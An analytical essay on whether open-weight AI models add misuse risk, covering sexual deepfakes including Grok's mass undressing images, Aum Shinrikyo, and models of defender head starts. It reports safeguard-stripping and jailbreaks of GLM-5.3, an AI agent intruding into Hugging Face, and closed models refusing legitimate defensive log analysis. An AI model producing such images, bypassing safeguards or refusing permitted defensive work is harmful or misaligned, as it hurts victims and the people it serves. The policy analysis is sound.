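Developers might be able to hold back the largest models for a while without losing most of the safety research that open weights allow. One reader pointed out that safety researchers had mostly worked with models much smaller than the largest open ones.

Open models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so they have caught up with Opus 4 in general ability. General scores don't measure how much a model helps with biology, so this doesn't settle whether Greenblatt's scenario has arrived. A few years without a pandemic wouldn't refute him either, because a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of a pandemic means, on average, one extra pandemic in a thousand years.

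### Sexual images as a test case

The objection that few people have a motive to cause harm is much weaker for AI-made sexual images of real people or children, a harm that the 2024 NTIA report also considered. Many people make these images, and the open models they use are small.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models adapted to depict particular individuals. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 variants examined closely, 96 per cent depicted women. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a variant could take as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The download count does not measure the number of victims, because some variants have no sexual purpose, one person may download many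 variants, and a single download can produce any number of images.

Many of the people responsible are weak actors. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims and 11 boys were involved in making or passing on the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, a wave of sexual deepfakes reached more than 200 schools and universities, as well as the armed forces. More than 80 per cent of the people police arrested were teenagers. The foundation also cites an 11-country study by UNICEF and two partner organisations, which found that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year.

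These figures don't show how many of the culprits used open weights themselves. Many teenagers use "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Kamachee and colleagues trace a supply chain behind such apps, in which a developer publishes a model, enthusiasts adapt it for sexual content, and others build an app that anyone can operate. Here too, many unskilled users depend on a few skilled people.

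The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, as Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. According to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, children in Britain made 420 reports of suspected fakes of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, though some of the images may not have been made with AI.

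The charity probably misses a good deal of AI-generated material, because its analysts record an image as AI-generated only when the source or the file's data indicates it, and they can't see what people make and keep on their own machines. Yet such material was a very small part of what they found in 2025. That year it appeared in realistic form in 491 of the reports the charity received, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154% in a year* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, so about one in 635 contained realistic AI-generated abuse material. One report can cover many images, but the comparison shows that the growth started from a low base.

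### Open weights or missing safeguards

The second premise holds for offenders who make illegal images of children. They prefer open models, which the Internet Watch Foundation calls "the tool of choice" because they run offline, accept any request and have no effective moderation. Its analysts have seen offenders warn each other off hosted services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, because those services might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use hosted services to make such images. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) likewise argues that local models make offending easier because they offer anonymity and are easy to customise.

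But a closed service produced sexual images on a large scale at the start of 2026. Users of the social network X could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

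The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images over eleven days, including some 23,000 of children. Its broad definition included images of people in swimwear or underwear. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000. That figure is not directly comparable with the Internet Watch Foundation's 6,310, which includes only images that meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. But even the lower estimate for women shows that a closed model can enable huge numbers of unskilled people to do this harm. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (AI Forensics, 2026) attributed the flood to a lack of guardrails.

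Earlier image models help separate the effect of openness from the effect of safeguards. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 closed in 2022, removed sexual material from its training data and blocked explicit requests. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Also in 2022, Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion with open weights. It had been trained on poorly filtered data, and it became a leading tool for making such images. Version 2 was also open, but the company filtered adult content out of its training data, and people who wanted sexual images had little use for it.

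| | Weak safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Stable Diffusion 1: heavy misuse | Stable Diffusion 2: little misuse |
| Closed | Grok, early 2026: heavy misuse | DALL-E 2: little known misuse |

In these four cases, the strength of the safeguards predicts the amount of misuse and openness does not. Four cases can't prove much, and misuse could spread more easily on Grok than on the others because Grok was built into a social network where users could see and copy each other's requests.

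The contrast between the two versions of Stable Diffusion is also less clear than it first looks. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 variants of version 1 tagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work, and only 186 of version 2. But version 2 had few variants of any kind. The number of tagged variants per 100 ordinary ones fell by about three-fifths, from 49 to 20, whereas the raw count fell by more than 99 per cent. People who disliked the filtered version could keep using the old one, so filtering limited the harm added by the new release but did not reduce the harm from the model already in circulation.

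Open weights make the most difference when a developer tries to stop misuse after releasing a model. On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X said Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. The company could have acted sooner, and Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still made sexual images in private. Stability AI could not restrict the first Stable Diffusion in this way because users could run their own copies. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users organised to save more than 5,000 of them and upload them to another site.

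Most of the volume is therefore due to missing safeguards, though open weights make the tools that produce it very hard to withdraw. So under the weak-actor argument, a release adds the most risk when it is the first capable model without effective safeguards, and much less when people can already get the same images from a careless company's website.

### Whether volume defeats the defences

The Internet Watch Foundation warns that AI-generated material could overwhelm the hotlines and police forces that deal with child abuse. Investigators also have to work out whether a picture shows a real child in danger, and a realistic fake can take up time that they need for a real victim. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite.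 These reports cover other kinds of exploitation as well as images. The figures show a rapidly growing workload, but they don't measure how many children the police failed to reach because of it.

Police can sometimes act against many offenders at once. In February 2025, forces from 19 countries acted against a group that distributed AI-generated abuse images. The operation identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. Investigators could find so many because the members had gathered in one network. Someone who makes such images but never shares them is much harder to find.

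Governments can also target the suppliers. Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce child abuse images, as bdnews24 (2026) reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*. Such a law targets the people who adapt the models, who are fewer than the people who use them, but it works less well once copies have spread.

The Grok episode suggests that the fourth premise has a limit, because the company that runs an image generator can stop most of the pictures with one change to its settings. A high volume of attempts overwhelms defenders who have to deal with each one separately. Defenders have to do that more often when a model's weights are open, because no single company can switch the model off.

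The fourth premise matters much less for biological weapons, since Greenblatt's estimate doesn't depend on attempts being common.

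## The argument that a few capable groups drive the risk

People who worry most about strong actors argue that a very destructive attack takes staff, money, equipment and patience as well as knowledge, so a group with all of these can do much more harm with the same model than an amateur can. They add that a few attacks cause most of the damage, so a modest rise in such a group's chance of success can outweigh small gains by thousands of amateurs. Open weights also suit a capable group because the group can run the model in private, retrain it on its own data and keep using it whatever the developer decides.

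The claim about staff and money is the best supported of these. In past terrorism, a few attacks caused a large share of the deaths, but that doesn't show that the strongest groups carried them out.

### Why the same help can be worth more to a group

The strong-actor argument holds that a model's advice is more valuable to groups that already have laboratories, money and trained people. It treats the advice and these resources as what economists call complements, meaning that having one makes the other more valuable.

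Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attackers get the knowledge right and also manage everything else, and a model raises everyone's chance of getting the knowledge right from 0.2 to 0.6 (all figures here are invented). An organised group with a 0.5 chance of managing the rest goes from a 0.10 chance of success to 0.30. A loner with a 0.005 chance of managing the rest goes from 0.001 to 0.003. Both chances triple, but the group's rises by 20 percentage points and the loner's by 0.2. On average, a hundred attempts by loners would add as many successful attacks as one attempt by the group.

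The group in this example is short of knowledge, which isn't true of every strong actor. If it had its own specialists and a 0.95 chance of getting the knowledge right, even a perfect model would raise its overall chance of success by only 2.5 percentage points. The argument works best for a group that has everything except expertise in the relevant field, and less well for a state weapons programme.

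The argument also assumes that the model advises people rather than replacing them. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) proposed that a group's size limits how often it can attack, because people have to plan and carry out each attack and the work can't be automated. It suggested that cyberattacks might need less labour, though still some. An AI system that could plan attacks or write the software would partly replace recruits, which would help someone working alone more than a group that already has recruits. It would not provide a laboratory or materials.

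Skill also affects how much someone can get out of a model. A novice may fail by following bad advice that an expert would be more likely to catch. Attackers with enough expertise and computing power can retrain a model on private data that the developer never had. Tse and colleagues also report that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, which are harder to run. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

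But expertise also makes a model's help less necessary, so whether experts gain more than novices will vary from task to task.

### A cult with money and scientists

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a historical test of this argument. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it ran the most extensive biological weapons programme uncovered outside a state. The cult began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided that the cult should hasten it.

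Aum was a strong actor by most measures. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and it built its own production facilities. The head of the biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, so the plans stayed within a small group.

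From 1990 to 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed nobody. It had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 five members released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Even this attack fell far short of the apocalypse that Asahara wanted.

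*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, draws on interviews with the cult's former leaders and their letters to examine its weapons programmes. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, calls the biological programme's failure "over determined", meaning that if the cult had overcome one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it. A model could have helped with some of these obstacles more than others.

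A chatbot could have helped Aum Shinrikyo most with facts. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) mentions a hypothesis that the group's lead scientist misunderstood a basic point about one of the agents he was working with. A chatbot could have corrected him, though the paper notes that the programme also failed for other reasons.

Practical skill is harder for a model to supply. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon. A model can coach someone through laboratory work, but it is less clear how far coaching can replace practice. A model also could not have supplied Aum with materials, and the group avoided legitimate suppliers, apparently because it feared that investigators could trace its purchases.

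The cult also managed its projects badly. Bleek describes short attention spans and little interest in technical difficulties. Aum went ahead with attacks even when its own tests gave no sign that the material worked. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It did not restart the biological programme until 1992. A model might have pointed out that a test had failed, but this would have helped only if Asahara had accepted the advice.

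So a model could have supplied part of what Aum lacked, but the group lacked several things. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes a more alarmed view, arguing that a similar group could do far more damage with AI guidance at every stage. It also says that some models without safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests. Guidance at every stage would matter much more than the answer to one question, because it could weaken several obstacles at once. But a high score on a written test is weak evidence that a model could have overcome Aum's practical and managerial failings.

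The Aum case supports the claim that serious attacks take more than information, since the group's biological weapons failed even though it had far more money and help than any lone attacker. The case gives less support to the idea that capable groups usually lack only one piece of the knowledge needed to cause a catastrophe. Bleek warns against generalising much from such an odd case, and a later group might be less inept. Aum also kept trying for years after repeated failures, when most people working alone would probably have given up.

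### Whether the worst attacks come from the strongest groups

A small number of attacks have caused a large share of deaths from terrorism. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest. Yet Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack that large during the period.

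The reason is that the number of attacks falls fairly slowly as the death toll rises. For attacks that killed at least ten people, the data fit a pattern called a power law, which implies roughly that:

*share of attacks killing at least x people ∝ x^−1.4*

An attack that kills ten times as many people is therefore only about 25 times rarer. If deaths followed this pattern exactly, the deadliest tenth of these attacks would account for about half of the deaths.

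Clauset and Gleditsch found that the number of people killed in a terrorist attack did not depend on the group's size or experience, and that an attack by a small group was as likely to be extremely deadly as an attack by a large one. Experienced groups did attack more often, with the median wait for the next attack falling from 124 days after a group's first attack to 21 days after its 25th. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* found that large and small attacks fit a single statistical pattern, which gives no reason to think that the largest attacks need a special kind of attacker.

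These findings weaken the inference from a few terrible events to a few strong groups, but they don't rule it out. Clauset and Gleditsch measured a group's size by its number of members, and a small group can still have money and experts. Their direct comparison of size with deaths covered only 80 groups and relied on expert estimates of membership to the nearest factor of ten. The attacks in the data involved weapons such as explosives, firearms and knives, which a small group can often get. Money and laboratories may matter more for an engineered virus, but there have been very few attempts from which to judge.

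Some kinds of harm, such as fraud and fake sexual images, do much of their damage through many separate incidents, so a group's ability to organise one enormous attack has little bearing on them.

### What a capable group gains from open weights

With a closed model, a group that spent several years planning an attack would risk being detected by the provider or losing access halfway through, and even a routine change to the service could disrupt its work. Open weights remove these risks. Aum's fear of being traced suggests it would have valued the privacy.

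Lone actors also value privacy, but a capable group can make much better use of the freedom to modify the model. The group may have specialist data to train the model on, people who can connect it to other software, and enough computing power to run many copies.

*Beyond the Binary* mentions an allegation that Chinese institutions used Meta's open models for military purposes, although the licence prohibited it. If this is true, even organisations in a rich state found a free foreign model useful, and the licence did not stop them. But they might have been able to do the same things with a Chinese model.

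### Zuckerberg's objection

The strong actors people fear most may not need anyone to publish a model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued this in his July 2024 open letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that hostile states are good at espionage and could easily steal a closed model, since the weights fit on a thumb drive. In his view, closing American models would not stop China from getting them and would mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies, because start-ups, universities and small businesses would miss out.

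Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has access to similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep malicious individuals and small groups in check. He compared this with Meta's social networks, where the company's powerful AI systems catch less sophisticated attackers, who often use weaker systems.

A state that could steal a developer's model or train a comparable one may still save time and money if the developer publishes the weights. The argument about theft has some force, because Bengio and colleagues report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. But as of December 2025 there was no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights, though some thefts may have remained secret. Stealing a model also takes skilled people and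 time, and the thief may be caught, whereas anyone can download an open model immediately. Training a comparable model is very expensive.

Many capable groups are also much weaker than China. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. If they succeed, an extortion gang couldn't steal a model, though a leading intelligence service still might. The gang can't afford to train one either, and neither could a cult like Aum. For such groups, an open release may be the only practical way to get a copy they fully control. Zuckerberg's point about espionage implies that open release adds less risk from the most powerful states, but it leaves much of the added risk from gangs, terrorists and poorer states.

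China's progress has since strengthened his case in one respect. The leading open models are now Chinese, so withholding American weights would deny China less than it would have in 2024. The same progress makes it harder for the United States to keep capable models from anyone else, because a gang that can't get an American model can download a Chinese one.

In July 2024, TIME raised a different objection to the idea that large institutions will keep small attackers in check. It pointed out that Zuckerberg's letter did not address the worry that AI might strengthen attackers while doing little for defenders. It quoted Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group Control AI, as saying that an attacker has to be lucky only once, while a defender has to be lucky every time. Miotti added that a virus can kill within days, while deploying a treatment can take years.

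Meta's experience with social networks is a better guide to harms like fraud than to harms like epidemics. If a filter misses a fraudulent post, the company can delete it later and improve the filter, but it can't undo an epidemic. Zuckerberg's argument also relies on defenders having more computing power than attackers, which is often true when a government faces a teenager but may be false when a hostile state attacks a hospital.

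A year later Zuckerberg sounded more cautious. In a blog post about "superintelligence", he said that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, 2025). He was conceding that publishing may not be the safest choice for every model, though the remark doesn't rebut the arguments in his letter.

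### How gains pass from strong actors to weak ones

The two positions are easiest to separate if each attacker has to adapt a model for itself. In practice, one group can do the work and share the result. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on tools and tricks that others have published.
- Skilled developers can modify a model with widely available software and a single powerful machine.
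- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build other software around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's.

Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between these tiers more important than any one tier, because ordinary users can run a model whose safeguards a professional team has already removed. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, but this is less reassuring once someone else has done it.

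People who republish a modified model may intend no harm and simply dislike the original's refusals. Those who do intend harm may have reason not to share their work. An intelligence service that trained a model on secret data would probably keep the model secret, and a gang might not want to help its rivals. The most dangerous modifications may therefore spread less than those that only remove refusals.

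Only part of a strong actor's advantage can pass to others in this way. Anyone who downloads a modified model gets whatever the team trained into it, including any specialist knowledge. They don't get the team's laboratory, money or experience, and they may not have a computer that can run a very large model. A skilled team can solve this last problem by training a smaller model to imitate the large one, though the smaller model may be less capable.

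This supports the weak-actor position because it counters the objection that amateurs can't remove safeguards themselves. The support is strongest for harms that an amateur can commit with only a computer, such as making fake nudes, and much weaker for biological weapons.

The publication of modified models supports the strong-actor position only in part. If only a few teams can make a dangerous modification, stopping them also protects against the people who would have used their work. But once a modified model is published, groups with fewer resources can use it to cause harm, even if only well-resourced groups can adapt the largest models. A forecast that counted only the well-resourced groups' own attacks would miss that harm.

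Stopping a particular team does more good when few others could do the same work. When a modification is easy, another team will probably publish something similar within days or weeks, so the first team's work adds little risk. Removing refusals is often easy, but adding a specialist ability may be much harder, particularly if it requires private data. In that case, a single team's decision to publish could make a lasting difference.

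Republication also affects what developers should check before a release. Tse and colleagues recommend full release only when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and modified versions. Developers can also build in a hidden signal, or fingerprint, that helps identify models derived from their own, but fingerprints are harder to preserve when anyone can alter the weights.

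## Which actors lack another route to the same capability

Keeping a model's weights private does little to stop a group that can get a similar model elsewhere. Zuckerberg made this point about hostile states, but it applies to some degree to everyone who might use the model, including defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calculates how long withholding a model delays each group, and so how much releasing it adds to what that group can do.

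In his illustrative figures, a release adds more than twice as much capability to unskilled attackers as to skilled ones, because skilled attackers would probably have found a substitute anyway. Skilled attackers could still be the greater danger, because danger also depends on how much harm each group does with the capability.

### Three groups and their substitutes

Commey distinguishes three groups. "Sophisticated adversaries" are strong actors, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, that can look for a substitute when a developer withholds a model. "Opportunistic adversaries" are weak actors who become more numerous when a capable model is easy to get. Defenders include the volunteers who maintain open-source software and the security staff of ordinary organisations.

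Without an open-weight model, a group might still get the same capability by building a comparable model, stealing a closed model's weights, buying access to a closed model through an intermediary, or waiting for another developer to publish a similar one. It might also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on the task. For example, a model that finds software flaws well may still be unable to carry out a whole break-in.

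Commey gives each group a rate at which it finds an adequate substitute while the developer withholds the model. A rate of 0.95 a year means an average wait of 1/0.95 years, or a little over twelve months. He assumes the chance of finding one in the next month stays the same however long the group has been looking. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. For example, an attacker with hypothetical rates of 0.2 for theft, 0.25 for distillation and 0.5 for rival releases would have a total rate of 0.95.

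### What a release adds to each group

With a constant rate λ, the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). A release gives the capability to everyone at once, so it helps a group only if that group would otherwise still be without it. If the capability is worth *q* to the group, the release raises the group's expected capability at time *t* by:

*added capability = q × e^(−λt)*

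Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, and he suggests the rate for opportunists may be close to zero. The table applies these rates with *q* set to 1 for everyone.

| Group | Rate per year | Added after 3 months | Added after 1 year | Added after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
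| Opportunistic adversaries | near 0 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

After one year, the release has added about 2.6 times as much capability to opportunists as to sophisticated adversaries. The two groups therefore add equal harm only if each unit of capability does about 2.6 times as much harm when sophisticated adversaries have it. Because this compares whole groups, harm per unit of capability must account for the number of attackers and attempts as well as the damage from each success.

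In the worked example with 100,000 weak actors and 20 strong ones, doubling both classes' chance of success added $100 million of yearly harm through strong actors and $10 million through weak ones. Allowing for substitutes at Commey's rates cuts the harm added through strong actors to about $39 million after a year, which is still more than the $10 million added through weak ones. But in the version where weak actors add $190 million, they add almost five times that reduced figure.

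The break-even factor also rises over time, from 1.3 after three months, when few sophisticated groups have found a substitute, to 6.7 after two years. Commey also measures the total time a group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. On that measure, his baseline rates imply a factor of 3.7.

### When the order reverses

In the table, defenders gain more from a release than sophisticated adversaries because Commey assumes that the adversaries find substitutes faster. He also gives a case where the adversaries find them more slowly, at a rate of 0.2 against 1.5 for defenders. In that case, after one year, the release has added 0.82 for the adversaries and 0.22 for the defenders. This might describe a terrorist group with few contacts facing large firms that can easily buy access to another company's closed model.

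The order can also reverse when the same model is more useful to attackers. In another of Commey's cases, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 2 and defenders a rate of 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to the adversaries. After one year, it adds 0.68 to the adversaries' capability and 0.61 to the defenders'. His baseline also gives the adversaries a slightly higher *q*, 1.10 against 0.95, which narrows the gap in the table to 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders.

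By the same reasoning, if a group with a laboratory and specialists gets more than 2.6 times as much use out of a model as opportunists do, the release adds more to the group's capability after a year than to theirs, even though the group has other routes to it.

### Whether weak actors really have no substitute

A rate near zero for opportunists is realistic only if nobody else publishes a comparable model, but rival developers do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model's hacking ability matched that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of a closed model from February 2026.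 Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

These lags suggest how long a closed developer can keep an ability from opportunists by withholding its weights. If a comparable open model takes six months to arrive on average (a rate of 2 a year), a release would add only about 0.14 to opportunists' capability after one year, rather than nearly 1.

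Sophisticated adversaries can download the rival model too. If Commey's rate of 0.95 covered only private routes such as theft, the rival model would reduce both groups' gains from the release in the same proportion. The sophisticated group's gain would fall to about 0.05, and the factor would stay at 2.6. But his rate includes rival releases. The more a sophisticated group depends on models that anyone can download, the closer its rate is to the opportunists' and the closer the factor is to 1. So the argument that withholding a model mainly delays weak actors depends on how good the strong actors' private routes are.

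*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that open models had made it pointless to debate restricting Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. That goes too far if a delay of a few months is useful. If comparable open models come out at an average rate of 2 a year, there is a 61 per cent chance that none will be out after three months.

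### Why removable safeguards can still deter people

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove a model's default safeguards and that many opportunists don't. In his baseline, safeguards prevent 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse but make the model 13 per cent less effective for defenders, since a model that refuses to write an attack may also refuse to help someone test their own network. The safeguards are worth having if the harm they prevent outweighs the defensive work and other benefits lost. If there is hardly any opportunistic misuse, the loss to defenders may be larger than the harm prevented.

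The 62 per cent is an assumption, and recent open models may deter fewer people. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and they knew which techniques to try. GLM-5.3 would still deter someone who gives up at the first refusal.

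Safeguards probably also deter a smaller share of actors over time, as skilled users publish copies of the models with the refusals removed. Commey assumes this share stays constant, and so may overstate how much safeguards prevent in later years.

Safeguards can obstruct defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the computer systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, and staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey recounts that commercial closed models refused the work because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished it with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. How often such refusals happen is unclear from one incident, but it illustrates why some defenders want a model they control.

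### When a head start works

A developer can give a model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later. In Commey's analysis, this "defender-first window" provides a real head start only if those defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, then:

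*chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the developer never published. The second part lowers that chance to account for the publication date. Commey's baseline deployment rate is 2.5 a year, which means defenders take about five months on average. In that baseline, a one-year window has a 70 per cent chance of working, and an endless one only 72 per cent. If defenders are slow (a rate of 0.5) and attackers fast (a rate of 4), even an endless window has only a one-in-nine chance of working.

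Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and planned to hold back the weights for only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At Commey's baseline rates, a two-week delay would give a head start only about 9 per cent of the time.

Anthropic had a longer head start with Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and made available only to trusted defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious software flaws. By late September, about five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that open models with similar ability were available. At the baseline rates, a five-month window works about 55 per cent of the time.

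But defenders may be slower than the baseline assumes. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software to maintainers and knew of fixes for 97, according to a message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). If maintainers had had those reports for three weeks on average, fixing 6 per cent of the flaws implies a deployment rate of about 1.1 a year. A five-month window would then work only 31 per cent of the time. This is a rough estimate from the first weeks, and fixes may have come faster later.

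A large organisation can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla used its early access to fix 271 in the Firefox browser. But users are protected only once they install the update, and publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. So a period of early access can end before the public is safe, even if developers have repaired the software.

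Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, make a stronger case for head starts. They model a race in which the defender must find a flaw, then write, test and distribute a fix, while the attacker only needs a working attack. Giving both sides a better model at the same time increases attacks, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. For each new model they considered, giving it to the defender first was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations. For Mythos Preview, they calculated a head start of about 168 days, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

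Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the developer publishes and can't find a substitute in the meantime, whereas Commey's adversaries can find one. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, Mythos Preview's actual head start was a little shorter than 168 days, so there is a practical risk that a rival ends the head start early. Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of simulated experts, and they don't present 168 days as a precise recommendation.

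Even a long head start protects only the people given access. ORF Middle East observes that the most capable American hacking models are available to a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody choosing those organisations can know who will be attacked next. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made a similar argument for publishing GLM-5.3, saying that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too.

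### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares four policies: controlled access through the developer's service, a head start for defenders followed by publication, immediate release with default safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. He scores each by its benefits minus its harms, including a one-off penalty for losses that arise because nobody can recall published weights.

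The sooner sophisticated adversaries can get a substitute, the better an open release scores relative to controlled access. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would let these adversaries do $100 million of harm a year, while its other effects would bring a net benefit of $40 million a year. If the adversaries had no substitute, withholding would be better by $60 million a year. At Commey's discount rate, release is better if their average wait for a substitute is shorter than about 1.9 years. If the net benefit were only $10 million a year, the wait would have to be shorter than about four months.

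Opportunistic misuse is one of the other effects of release. If it is severe enough to make those effects harmful on balance, withholding the model is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. The argument that states will get a comparable model anyway is therefore not enough to justify release. Withholding a model doesn't reduce what a state can do if it already has a comparable one, but it may still be justified because it prevents harm by weak actors.

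On Commey's baseline figures, a head start of 1.72 years scores best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. He warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because he considered no head start longer than two years. He then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 settings and recorded the best policy in each.

| Policy | Share of settings in which it scores best |
|---|---|
| Open release with default safeguards | 43.6% |
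| Head start for defenders, then open release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Controlled access is best in 2.5 per cent of settings when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it is in the highest quarter. The speed at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes has a smaller effect. Controlled access is best in 25.3 per cent of settings where they are slowest and 12.9 per cent where they are fastest. Within these ranges, the case for withholding a model depends more on how much harm weak actors would do than on how quickly strong actors could get around the restriction.

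### How much the results can support

The shares in the table depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of settings with narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones, where it is almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4 per cent. Its share also depends on the assumed benefits of openness, falling from 31.5 per cent of settings where those benefits are smallest to 6.5 per cent where they are largest.

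In the calculation, an actor either has access or doesn't, but real substitutes are often partial. An open model may match the withheld one at finding flaws but be much worse at exploiting them. A group may also have the weights but be unable to use them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, so most small hospitals and most teenagers could not run it. When Commey allowed for delays between publication and use, immediate release with safeguards was better than a head start only if defenders could start using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries.

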